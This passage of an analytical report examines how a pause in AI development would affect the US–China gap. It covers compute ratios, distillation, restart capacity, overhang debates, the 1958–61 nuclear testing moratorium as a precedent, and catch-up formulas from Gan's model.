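| 10 times | 14 months |
| 16 times | 12 months |
| 60 times | 8 months |

A follower that also adds chips needs less time. If it doubles its stock every year, a fivefold yearly fall in the compute required has the same effect as a tenfold fall, and the lag drops from 21 months to 14. The sixtyfold figure may be too high for broad capability, because MIRI measured capability with the Artificial Analysis index, which puts Chinese models closest to the frontier.

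The Institute may also be counting distillation twice. Later models often learn from the outputs of earlier ones, which is one reason they need less compute. If the historical data include such models, the 13 months already reflect some of the benefit from distillation that the Institute subtracts in its last step.

ChinaTalk's own adjustments don't fit the estimate well either. It adds two months for unreleased models, which brings the lag to nine months. It also thinks China gains somewhat more than 6.5 months from American work, since distillation isn't the only source of help. If both are right, China would trail by more than 15.5 months without that help, but the compute ratio implies only 13. The close match between the Institute's result and Epoch AI's average is therefore weak confirmation.

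### What a follower gains from the leader

The Institute estimates that distillation recovers two doublings, which is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Whether this estimate is plausible depends on how much diffusion helps, meaning everything a follower gains from the leader's work.

Epoch AI points out in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that a tenfold compute gap remains tenfold if both sides can use a better method equally well. It doubts that laboratories with little compute will invent better methods faster than their richer rivals. Rich laboratories can test more ideas, test them at larger scale and pay researchers more, although scarcity does encourage efficiency and DeepSeek has found important savings. AI Futures Project makes a stronger claim for the importance of compute. In its model, a thousandfold increase in the number of excellent researchers makes progress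 only 25 times faster, because they have to wait for chips to test their ideas. If that is roughly right, a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent would matter little. But the model describes a future in which AI systems do the research, which nobody has observed.

Copying ideas helps followers more than it helps leaders. In 2021 a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with little public information about it. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. People who change employers take ideas with them, and companies can learn a lot about a rival's model by reading its documentation and talking to it. But leaders also learn from followers, particularly when followers publish their work. And a follower that knows exactly what to do may still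 need a three-month training run.

Training data can also get cheaper with time. Frontier laboratories pay high prices for new datasets and for environments where models learn by trial and error. ChinaTalk writes that sellers often offer these to more customers months later at far lower prices. A follower that pays a tenth of the price can spend the difference on chips.

Distillation most clearly favours followers, because the leader has no better model to learn from. A Chinese company that distils an American model gets the results of expensive training without repeating it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) adds that American data centres produce the answers the follower trains on, which leaves the follower's own chips free, and that other Chinese developers can then distil from the first company's model.

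DeepSeek's experiments offer some of the best evidence on how much compute distillation saves. The company trained smaller models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. According to Epoch AI, the saving in pre-training compute was several-fold on a test of graduate-level science and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. Scores on the science test fell with model size, from 71.5 percent for R1 to 62.1 percent for a student model with 32 billion parameters and 33.8 percent for one with 1.5 billion. Epoch AI weakly guesses that, across a broad set of skills, distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. A fourfold gain fits that guess, but so do threefold and sixfold gains, which would equal about 5 and 8.5 months at 3.25 months per doubling.

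Some specialists think that the American debate exaggerates the importance of distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes it as useful for teaching a model to begin reasoning but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Kyle Chan said that distillation can improve models only so far and that Chinese laboratories have made genuine innovations. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* accepts that it can make catching up in a particular area much faster, but calls the effect of the campaigns that Anthropic exposed very mixed. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, however, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times.

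American companies have begun to test this by restricting distillation. Anthropic says its new defences have so far cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If distillation is worth half the gap, the next Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind. The result will be hard to interpret, however, because the US government tightened access to chips at the same time. Rivals can also still learn from a model's programming work because, as ChinaTalk notes, companies can hide its reasoning but not the actions it takes on a customer's computer.

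ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has forbidden the company's AI division to distil other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites Chinese media that paraphrased one of his reasons, which is that copying Claude can keep narrowing the gap but will hardly allow ByteDance to overtake. In a pause, H would lose the help of distillation as it drew level with P's last model.

### Equal models, unequal power

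In spring 2025, Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but he argued that this was the wrong measure for Americans to watch and would matter less than people feared. He compares compute to a factory's production lines. A company with few of them can still build one excellent product, but it can't build many or sell them widely. He calls the copies of a model that a country can run its "AI workers". Their work in laboratories, factories and offices makes the economy more productive, which pays for more compute.

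Chinese models didn't catch up in 2025, at least on Epoch AI's index, but Heim's argument doesn't depend on that forecast. Events that summer supported the rest of his argument. Moonshot's Kimi K2 topped global rankings, and within days Moonshot admitted that its service was painfully slow. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. The chip shortage hadn't stopped either company from training a strong model, but it limited how many people could use one.

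One objection is that chips give a country power only when somebody uses them for something important. Heim partly concedes this, writing that the compute advantage will be decisive "if leveraged strategically". American chips belong to private companies, most of which bought them to serve customers. Amazon says it can't meet demand for computing power this year or next, so the government couldn't redirect Amazon's chips without taking them from paying customers.

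A pause greatly widens the gap between the compute a developer owns and the compute it uses. Suppose P has 16 units of compute and H has 1, and P's pause limits research to 3 percent of its stock, or 0.48 units. If H uses 60 percent of its stock for research, it has the lead in research compute with 0.6 units, although it owns a sixteenth as much compute as P. P's other 15.5 units can still run AI workers if the pause allows deployment, and then Heim's argument largely holds. A cap on all uses would idle those units too. Even with deployment allowed, P's additional AI workers would be worth less once H had a better model, because extra copies don't help with tasks that every copy fails.

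### How the ratio moves in a pause

None of the pauses described earlier freezes the compute ratio. Each side's stock grows when it buys or rents more chips, and shrinks when chips fail, operators retire them or rental providers cut off access. In the table, P again starts with 16 units and H with 1. The growth rates are illustrative.

| What happens over 24 months | P | H | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
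| Both double their stock every year | 64 | 4 | 16 to 1 |
| P stops buying; H doubles every year | 16 | 4 | 4 to 1 |
| As above, and P also loses 10 percent of its chips a year | 13 | 4 | 3.2 to 1 |
| Both double every year, then H loses a rented third | 64 | 2.7 | 24 to 1 |
| P adds 16 units a year and H 0.32, a fiftieth as much | 48 | 1.64 | 29 to 1 |

Purchases affect the lead most. If P stops buying chips while H doubles its stock every year, the ratio of P's stock to H's falls by three quarters in two years, even if P keeps every chip it has. Whether P's companies would keep buying depends on what the pause allows them to sell. They would have less reason to buy chips for training, but they could still need new ones to serve customers. According to a May 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for model output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.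 A halt on large training runs would leave that demand in place, whereas a cap on chip ownership would end purchases directly.

Ageing has a slower effect. Chips lose little speed as they get older, but some break, and old ones do less work per unit of electricity than new ones. An operator with limited electricity may therefore retire working chips to make room for better ones. If P stops buying chips, it can't replace those it loses to breakage or retirement. Newer chips may also give H more computing power from the same electricity, though export controls limit which ones it can obtain.

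Rented access can disappear much faster than chips wear out. Most of the compute that Chinese companies rent is in Southeast Asia, especially Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take it home. American rules against selling the best chips to China didn't prevent such arrangements. After a scandal involving Nvidia and Megaspeed, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting to Chinese users, and Tom's Hardware reports that the region now has spare capacity. If P's companies rent that capacity, the ratio rises both because H loses compute and because P gains it.

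H can respond by making more of its own chips. DeepSeek is already moving its software to Huawei chips. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found Chinese hardware improving on many measures but still facing major bottlenecks, including memory. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16 percent of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 use Chinese-made memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. AI Futures Project thinks China could make significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s if America enforces its controls poorly, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them well. H's compute during a two-year pause would therefore depend largely on how many foreign chips it could still buy, smuggle or rent, though over ten years its own factories could change the ratio.

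## The capacity to resume development

Three quantities describe a participant's resumption capacity, which model scores and chip counts do not measure. The restart delay is the time between the decision to resume and full-speed development. The speed after restart is how fast the participant's best model improves, for example in ECI points a month. The regained share is the fraction of the paused months that the participant eventually makes up. A participant that pauses for 24 months and ends up 6 months behind where it would have been without a pause has regained 18 months, or 75 percent.

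A participant can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A company might start a large run within a week but improve no faster than before the pause, and so never regain any of the lost time. Another might need six months to restart but then make up most of what it missed. A government alarmed by the holdout's latest model will care most about the delay and the first few months of progress, but the share of lost time it regains matters more for its position ten years later.

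### What a paused developer keeps and loses

| Component | What makes it grow in a pause | What makes it decay |
|---|---|---|
| Usable chips and power | Continued purchases, new data centres | Breakage, retirement, sales, lost electricity contracts |
| Teams | Permitted experiments, safety research, work on existing products | Resignations, a lack of recruits, no practice on large runs |
| Data and training environments | Use by customers, new licences, falling prices | Tasks that have become too easy, outdated software |
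| Unreleased models | Runs finished just before the halt | Progress by rivals |
| Untested ideas | Small experiments, published research | Leaks, departures, changes in hardware |
| Legal permission | A fixed date or condition for ending the pause | Extensions, new licensing rules, court cases |

Chips take longer to replace at larger scales. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory can rent a modest number almost at once, but needs about half a year to buy up to $1 billion worth. A new data centre takes one to two years, a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Companies sometimes move much faster, as xAI did when it built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. If P stopped all construction during its pause, it could still start a run on its old chips the day the pause ended, so its restart delay might be short. But its progress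 could slow soon afterwards while it waited for bigger data centres.

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger argues that investors could return soon after a ban, but that staff who had moved to other careers would take longer to win back. If students expect a ban to last more than a few years, they may never enter the field. Staff who leave P may also go to work for H.

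Unreleased models are the quickest to use. P could release one on the first day after the pause, without any new training, and P's researchers could use it to write code for the next run. But an unreleased model loses value as H advances. In the running example, H improves at half P's old speed and matches P's last model in month 12. If H continues at that speed, it will be 7.5 points further on by month 24. An unreleased model that was six months ahead of P's other models when the pause began would then be only as good as H's best.

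P also needs permission to use all this. Heninger describes how, in 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. A conference in 1975 replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Regulators later relaxed some of them, but the rules remain tighter than before the halt. A government that ends an AI pause may likewise replace it with licences and inspections, so P could have its chips and staff ready and still wait months for approval.

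### Two models of a restart

An overhang is progress that becomes possible during a pause but that nobody makes until the pause ends. Most of the debate about it concerns safety. If AI improves very quickly after a pause, researchers and governments will have little time to study each new model before the next arrives. But a participant that has fallen behind a holdout would welcome the rapid progress, because a large overhang amounts to a high regained share.

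Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang*, published by AI Impacts, sets out the dispute over whether a laboratory can recover the progress it loses in a pause. In one simple model, progress resumes at its old rate, so a 24-month pause leaves the laboratory permanently 24 months behind where it would have been. In the other, an underlying trend continues during the pause and the laboratory returns to it afterwards.

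The table shows both cases for P, and a third in which P regains half the paused months. P was gaining 1.25 points a month before the pause, and its last model is scored as zero. It restarts in month 24 without delay, and any catching up takes a year.

| Month | No pause | Old rate | Half regained | Return to trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 37.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 22.5 |
| 36 | 45 | 15 | 30 | 45 |
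| 48 | 60 | 30 | 45 | 60 |

To return to the trend within a year, P has to improve by 3.75 points a month, three times its old rate. In the halfway case, P improves at twice its old rate for a year and then stays 12 months behind the trend.

All three versions of P eventually overtake H, which is 7.5 points ahead in month 24. P needs 12 months at the old rate, four in the halfway case and about two and a half if it is returning to the trend. These figures assume that H doesn't speed up by learning from P's new models. They also exclude the restart delay, which can postpone the overtaking by more than its own length. If P needed six months to get ready and then improved at the old rate, it would overtake H in month 48 instead of month 36, because H would keep improving while P prepared.

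Stein-Perlman thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two models but doesn't know where. Much depends on how far computing power can substitute for experience. He asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same amount of compute in 2018 would have been. If it would have been only a little weaker, a laboratory with enough chips could skip several steps after a pause, but if it would have been much weaker, the laboratory would first need the methods that others had developed in between. He also asks whether a laboratory could make good use of 10^28 FLOP today or would waste most of the extra compute. He expects such a run would go better if the laboratory had completed one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier.

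AI progress also speeds up further progress. Better models bring in revenue, investors, researchers and user data, and they help with the research itself. A pause interrupts these effects. Stein-Perlman therefore considers a full return to the trend less realistic than it would be if only chips mattered.

How fast progress resumes also depends on how the pause ends. A gradually rising ceiling on training compute would release the stored-up progress slowly, but a ceiling that expired or that a court struck down could release it all at once. Stein-Perlman also mentions a "Sputnik moment", in which a government lifts the limit because it fears a rival's progress. For P, with H moving ahead, this seems the most likely reason for a sudden restart, and it would come at a bad time. Stein-Perlman argues that time is most valuable for safety work when models are close to being very dangerous, and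 that a jump after two idle years would give society less chance to adapt than two years of steady progress.

### The search for precedents

Heninger looked for other technologies that had jumped back to their old trend after a pause. He examined several hundred graphs from 21 case studies of technological progress and from a database with 135 entries, most of which record costs and production volumes. He found no precedent, which would have required a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, and then rapid growth because something had kept improving during the pause.

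The land speed record came closest to returning to its old trend after a pause. Nobody broke the record between 1939 and 1947. The Second World War had diverted industry to other work, but it had also produced the jet engine. Major progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car took the record. Two years of extremely rapid progress followed, but the record didn't quite reach its old trend and soon stalled again. Heninger points out that few people spent much money on fast cars. Had the technology been more important, somebody might have used the jet engine earlier.

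Optical cables did return to their old trend after a pause, but the technology itself caused that pause, because engineers had to solve three problems at once before the next generation would work. Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, is an example of a ban that the government fully lifted. Manufacturing improved greatly in those years, yet Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Heninger couldn't find data on production costs that would settle the question.

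Naval building is another candidate. Treaties limited battleships in the 1920s and 1930s while aircraft kept improving, and during the Second World War the United States built aircraft carriers at an enormous rate. But the war would have set off a building boom with or without the treaties, so the case doesn't show how much of the boom was catching up rather than mobilisation.

Heninger concludes that AI development would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than jump back to its trend, though he still considers an overhang plausible. One reason he gives is that governments rarely lift bans completely. This may explain why there are few precedents, but it has little bearing on how fast P could restart, since that question arises only once P's government has decided to lift the pause. His other reasons apply more directly to P. A ban drives away investors and talent, and it may also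 slow chip development, because AI companies are among the main buyers of graphics processors and the only buyers of Google's specialised AI chips.

### What two years of chips and ideas are worth

AI may still differ from Heninger's examples because its most important inputs could keep improving during a partial pause. If large training runs were halted, companies would still need new chips to serve customers, and researchers could still look for better methods in small experiments.

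Suppose that, without a pause, P doubles its chips every year and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold every year. Both figures are in line with published estimates. Epoch AI, for example, thinks OpenAI's computing stock has grown about 2.2 times a year. In 24 months P would have four times the chips and methods a hundred times as efficient, together equivalent to 400 times the compute, or an increase of 2.6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so if P accumulates a given share of these orders of magnitude during the pause, it could regain the same share of the paused months.

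| What continues during the pause | Orders of magnitude ready at restart | Highest regained share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods, both at full speed | 2.6 | 100% |
| Chips at full speed, methods at half speed | 1.6 | 62% |
| Methods at half speed, no new chips | 1.0 | 38% |
| Chips at full speed, no new methods | 0.6 | 23% |
| Neither | 0 | 0% |

P can return to its old trend if both inputs keep growing during the pause, but can only resume at its old rate if neither does. The two sides of the overhang dispute may therefore be imagining different pauses. A halt on large training runs would put P in the upper half of the table, especially since final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A strict ban on capability research would leave P with only whatever extra chips it had bought.

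The percentages are upper limits because they assume that every method that works in a small experiment also works in a large run. Stein-Perlman notes that some improvements become possible, or worth using, only at large scale. P would not find out which of its ideas worked until after the restart. Stein-Perlman also doubts that a limit on training compute would speed up the search for better methods, since the people who make training runs bigger can't easily switch to inventing algorithms.

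### Nuclear testing after the moratorium

The United States and the Soviet Union both resumed nuclear testing in 1961 after a pause of nearly three years. In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower had announced that the United States would suspend nuclear tests for a year from 31 October while it negotiated a ban with the Soviet Union. Soviet tests stopped a few days after the American ones. The moratorium covered explosions but not weapons design, so it was more like a halt on large training runs than a ban on AI research.

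The Soviet government announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded its first device on 1 September. It carried out 45 tests in 65 days, according to the foreword to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), a history that the US Atomic Energy Commission commissioned from a scientist who had helped direct American tests. A series that large needed long preparation, so the Soviet Union must have started getting ready well before the announcement. The two days between announcement and explosion therefore don't measure the restart delay, which runs from the decision to resume, a date outsiders may not know.

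The United States had dismantled most of its test equipment in Nevada and the Pacific. The military had stopped planning for atmospheric and underwater tests in January 1960, and the task force that had run the Pacific tests closed on 30 June 1961, two months before the Soviet Union resumed testing. The weapons were a smaller problem, since the Los Alamos laboratory had five devices ready for testing in May 1961. But its director, Norris Bradbury, wrote that it lacked suitable holes for them and cable for measuring the explosions. Deepening the holes would take eight to twelve weeks, and the cable and electronics could take up to three months.

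American officials also feared what the Soviet Union would conclude if it saw them preparing. General Austin Betts, who directed weapons work at the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that news of preparations might suggest the United States was not negotiating in good faith. In June he could not think of a way to drill the holes Los Alamos wanted without attracting attention.

Even so, the United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the first Soviet explosion. Atmospheric tests in the Pacific took much longer, resuming only in 1962, and some went badly. A high-altitude test named Bluegill succeeded on the fourth attempt. Loss of radar tracking ruined the first attempt, and a rocket failed in flight on the third. These tests used new and complicated arrangements of rockets and instruments, so the moratorium was probably not the only cause of these problems.

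Four of Ogle's colleagues finished the book after his death and tried to explain why underground testing had recovered faster. During the moratorium, the laboratories had kept some of their test specialists busy with related work, including Plowshare, a programme to use nuclear explosions for engineering projects such as digging canals. Ogle's colleagues attribute this to luck rather than planning for a restart. They also think the United States would have been slower to resume if the Soviet Union had ended the moratorium a year or more earlier, because the laboratories had lost test staff at first and then rebuilt their teams. The capacity to resume can therefore recover during a pause, even if it falls at first.

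No similar programme had preserved the teams and equipment for atmospheric tests. The contrast is good evidence that related work shortens a restart, since both kinds of test involved the same country and the same pause. The comparison is imperfect, however, because atmospheric tests also needed ships, aircraft and island bases, and would have taken longer to arrange anyway.

The moratorium also showed the danger of relying on untested designs. Robert Thorn, deputy director of Los Alamos, told Congress in 1985 that the laboratory had certified some weapons during the moratorium without testing them, because it trusted its theory and computer programs. When it later tested them, some worked and others didn't. Thorn and Ogle's colleagues opposed a complete test ban, so they had reason to stress the failures. But P could run into the same problem with training methods it has tried only in small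 experiments.

### The price of staying ready

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted on four safeguards, one of which, Safeguard C, required the United States to keep the facilities and resources needed to resume atmospheric tests promptly. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963) lists the targets for resuming tests in its record of a congressional hearing that October.

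| Kind of test | Time from decision to first test |
|---|---|
| Proof tests of weapons already in the stockpile | About 2 months |
| Tests of complete operational systems | 2 to 3 months |
| Tests of new weapon designs | About 3 months |
| Tests of the effects of explosions | About 6 months |

Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the committee that each target applied to the first test of its kind and that others would take longer. His agency expected to spend $121 million on readiness over 20 months and $20 million to $25 million a year after that. The $121 million included $53 million for instruments and rockets, $28 million for other equipment and regular flying exercises, $22 million for construction and $18 million for fitting out aircraft. The Defense Department planned to spend another $42 million on Johnston Island in the Pacific, mainly to enlarge it.

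Another safeguard was meant to keep good scientists at the laboratories. The Joint Committee considered 12 building projects worth $17.9 million, including a larger cafeteria at the Livermore laboratory in California. Betts said the government had decided to improve the laboratories to show their staff that weapons work still mattered to the country. When a congressman asked whether the purpose was partly psychological, Betts agreed.

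Readiness was hard to sustain even with this support. President John F. Kennedy had said early in 1962 that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place. At first the Air Force set aside special aircraft and held realistic exercises with laboratory staff. As a return to atmospheric tests seemed less likely, the money went to other programmes. Equipment became obsolete, other agencies took over the land and the experienced staff left. For practical purposes, Ogle's colleagues write, the programme ended in 1975, when the Air Force withdrew its support and President Gerald Ford deleted the word "promptly" from the safeguard. The United States never resumed atmospheric tests, so the targets of two to six months were never put to the test.

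Underground testing continued throughout this period. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, writes that the 1963 treaty helped the superpowers develop their weapons by making underground tests routine. Yet John Foster, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, wrote in his foreword to Ogle's book that underground work preserved only a small fraction of what atmospheric tests would require. A halt on large training runs could have a similar effect on P. Its researchers would continue to invent and test methods, but its engineers would lose practice in keeping tens of thousands of chips working together for months.

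### Skills that nobody has written down

Some of this practical skill is what sociologists call tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a job and can't fully put into words. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) uses historical records and the recollections of weapons designers to argue that this knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. It argues that if design work stopped and the designers had nobody to train, the world would in a qualified sense have uninvented the bomb. A country that later wanted to make one would have to reinvent part of the process instead of copying it from documents.

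Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of this knowledge as one way to make disarmament last. He describes a nuclear weapons complex as a network of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, which a state has to take apart if it wants disarmament to be hard to reverse. By the same reasoning, a participant that wants to be able to restart after an AI pause has to maintain the whole equivalent network, of which chips are only one part.

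Large AI training runs also depend on tacit knowledge. An experienced engineer may notice that a run is going wrong before the standard measurements show it, or remember why the team abandoned a promising method two years earlier. This knowledge would probably decay less than MacKenzie and Spinardi describe. They were concerned with the retirement of a whole generation, and few engineers would retire during a 24-month pause. AI developers also store far more of their work in a form they can reuse, including code, training logs and the models themselves. A future AI system might help new staff understand it.

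Resignations could do more damage than retirements, because AI researchers can readily find other work and a few people may hold much of the knowledge about a particular part of the training process. Researchers' skills can also go out of date if chips and methods change while they are not running large models. After 24 months, P might have a complete record of how it trained its last model but no team that had trained a large model on its newest chips.

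### Company pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their development work for a few weeks in 2026. The pauses show that a large AI company can stop and restart part of its work while the rest of the company keeps operating. They are much weaker evidence about how P would fare after two years, because few of the components in the table above can change much in a few weeks. Staff expect to return to their old projects, investors have little reason to leave, and the chips barely age. A company that pauses voluntarily also doesn't have to wait for a legislature to change the law before resuming.

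A pause of a few weeks is also too short to measure the regained share. At 15 points a year, a laboratory that stopped all progress for three weeks would lose about 0.9 points on Epoch AI's index, less than the one-point difference that Epoch disregards when it measures lags. A laboratory that made up the whole loss would therefore look the same as one that made up none of it. After a 24-month pause, the two would differ by 30 points.

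### How one could measure it

None of the published estimates of model and compute leads measures resumption capacity, and there appears to be no standard way to measure it. AI Impacts suggests measuring overhang by how much larger a training run a laboratory could carry out if it were free to, in orders of magnitude of compute. This is a useful start, but it leaves out the restart delay.

To estimate P's restart delay, an inspector could start with its staff. The inspector would need to know how many of the people who ran the last large training run still work there, in which roles, and how long ago they did similar work. The total number of chips would be less informative than how many have power and fast connections, and how soon P could move them from serving customers to training. The inspector would also need to check whether the training software works on the newest chips, whether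 the data licences are still valid, and which approvals the law requires before a run can begin.

Speed after restart is harder to predict. One indicator is the largest scale at which P has tested its new methods, together with how accurately its small experiments have predicted the results of larger ones. Another is the amount of computing capacity already under construction. To estimate the regained share, the inspector would also need a forecast, made before the pause, of how P would have progressed without it. Otherwise P could choose a convenient trend afterwards and claim to have returned to it.

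The best test would be a rehearsal. Safeguard C included regular exercises in which crews flew test missions without exploding anything. P could likewise assemble the chips and the team for a large training run, start it and stop it after a few hours. This would show how long the preparations took and whether the chips worked together at full speed. It would not show whether the new methods produced a better model, because that would take a complete run, which the pause forbids. A rehearsal could also be mistaken for the start of a real run unless the terms of the pause allowed rehearsals and inspectors could watch the run stop.

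## How long a holdout needs to match a stopped leader

P's readiness to restart matters more if H needs two years to match P's last model than if it needs six months. In the running example, H draws level in month 12, but that date is an assumption. There are two ways to calculate it: from how much of H's speed depends on P, or from how quickly the computing power needed for a given capability falls. For a holdout with a sixteenth of the leader's compute, the results range from about eight months to two and a half years.

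### Own research and diffusion

An economist at Texas A&M University, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, treats the follower's progress as the sum of two parts. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, called a. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month. If G is the gap and δ is that share, then

follower's speed = a + δG

While the leader keeps improving, the follower always has something new to copy. Once the leader stops, each month of copying leaves less to copy the next month. A follower that closes a tenth of the gap each month gains 1 point when the gap is 10 points but only 0.1 when it is 1 point. This pattern is plausible for distillation, since a model nearly as good as its teacher already gives many of the same answers. The follower's own research doesn't slow as the gap shrinks, so it accounts for almost all of the follower's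 progress by the end.

The gap reaches zero after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a

T is the catch-up time in months, ln is the natural logarithm and G is the gap on the day the leader stops. The ratio u is the follower's gain from diffusion on that day divided by its gain from its own research. If u is 4, diffusion supplies four fifths of the follower's speed.

A follower that was keeping pace before the halt had a lag equal to the gap divided by its speed, or G / (a + δG). Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives

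T / lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

The right-hand side approaches 1 as u approaches zero, and it rises with u. A follower that copies nothing therefore needs exactly as long to catch up as it was behind, and the more a follower copies, the longer it needs. The table applies the formula to a follower with a six-month lag.

| Share of speed from diffusion at the halt | u | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
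| None | 0 | 6 months |
| 50% | 1 | 8.3 months |
| 80% | 4 | 12.1 months |
| 90% | 9 | 15.4 months |
| 95% | 19 | 18.9 months |

All five followers would look the same on a leaderboard before the halt. The one that copies least is the biggest threat to P, because it does not slow down when P stops.

In Gan's main case, the lag is six months and the catch-up time T is 12 months, twice the lag, so u is about 3.9. Diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's speed at the halt and closes about 13 percent of the gap each month. In the running example, the gap was 7.5 points and H had been gaining 1.25 points a month, so H's own research adds about 0.25 points a month.

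| Months since P stopped | Gap | H's speed per month | Share from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 points | 1.25 points | 80% |
| 3 | 4.4 points | 0.84 points | 70% |
| 6 | 2.3 points | 0.56 points | 55% |
| 9 | 0.9 points | 0.38 points | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.25 points | None |

H closes about 69 percent of the gap in the first six months and needs another six to close the rest. Extrapolating from its first three months would suggest that it catches up after about seven. In the earlier version of the example, H moved steadily at half of P's old speed and also caught up in month 12, but the gap in month 6 was 3.75 points.

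The two versions differ more after H catches up. By month 24, H is 7.5 points ahead of P's last model if it continues at a steady half speed, but only 3 points ahead if it has to rely on its own research at 0.25 points a month. P could then restart at its old rate and overtake in about three months, compared with 12 in the previous section. H's lead would be larger if its own research sped up, but a holdout that has caught up mainly by copying is poorly equipped to extend its lead. Epoch AI likewise thinks that a company with little compute could overtake companies with more only by improving its methods and data faster than they do.

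The same law applies to a leader that slows down instead of stopping. In the constant-speed case, H can never overtake P if P advances at least as fast as H does through its own research, which is 0.25 points a month here. If P continued at half its old speed, the gap would shrink from 7.5 points towards about 2.8 and stay there. A small amount of permitted progress could therefore preserve P's model lead indefinitely, as long as H still depended on P for most of its progress.

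### Where the twelve months come from

Gan took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation published on 5 August 2026. It puts the raw American lead at about four to eight months. It attributes much of China's progress to distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America, and estimates that "if the US halted, China would take approximately a year to catch up".

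The post does not explain how it arrived at either the lead of four to eight months or the figure of one year. The group had spent most of a week on the proposals and called them less polished than its earlier work. The lead agrees with the measured lags described earlier in this report. The one-year figure is an informed guess by professional AI forecasters, and nobody has observed how fast Chinese companies progress when American ones stop. Gan describes the group's figures as "judgments".

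The formula yields 12 months because Gan chose its inputs to do so, which limits what it can establish. The diffusion share is whatever value reconciles the catch-up time with the lag. If the catch-up time is 12 months, diffusion has to supply 94 percent of the follower's progress with a lag of four months, but only 58 percent with a lag of eight. Across the group's own range for the lag, the share of progress that the follower produces itself therefore varies from 6 to 42 percent. The Institute for Progress's estimate that distillation recovers half of the lead implied by compute can't settle the diffusion share, because it measures months of lead rather than a share of monthly progress.

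The formula is more useful for working out what happens when something changes. Gan does this with a fuller model in which research speeds up. In it, chips double every six months, research speed rises with the square root of the compute put into it, and better models make research more productive. When the model is fitted to the same two judgments, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

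| Change to the follower | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.3 months |
| Speed of its own research cut by 25 percent | 13.5 months |
| Diffusion rate halved | 14.9 months |

Halving diffusion adds only about three months, even though diffusion supplies most of H's progress at the start. This is because slower copying keeps the gap wider for longer, which leaves H more to copy. Gan uses the growth and speed changes to represent chip restrictions, and the diffusion change to represent better security for algorithms. Gan does not estimate what either measure would cost or whether a government could achieve it.

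The model also applies the two judgments to a later period. AI Futures Project was writing about American and Chinese companies in August 2026. Gan's scenario begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning, for which the group's members give median dates from 2027 to 2030. By then the lag could be longer or shorter than six months. Chinese companies could also find copying harder if American companies used their best models mainly inside their own laboratories.

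### A holdout without help

P's companies might cut H off completely by withdrawing their models from public use and closing every other route for copying. Gan gives a formula for the catch-up time without diffusion:

T = (1/γ) ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL)) / κ]

L is the follower's lag in months, measured along the leader's full-speed path. Research capacity is how much research a side's compute supports, and γ is its monthly growth rate. Under the square-root assumption, research capacity doubles every 12 months if chips double every six, so γ is ln 2 / 12, or about 5.8 percent a month. κ is the follower's research capacity as a fraction of the leader's. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute has a κ of √(1/16), or 1/4.

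The expression 1 − e^(−γL) represents the research that the leader did in the L months before it stopped, which the follower has to repeat. Dividing by κ lengthens the catch-up for a follower with less capacity, and the logarithm accounts for the growth of that capacity over that time. The table gives the results for a six-month lag. Gan gives the figures for equal compute and for a leader with twice the follower's compute, and the rest come from the formula.

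| Leader's compute relative to the follower's | κ | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 4.4 months |
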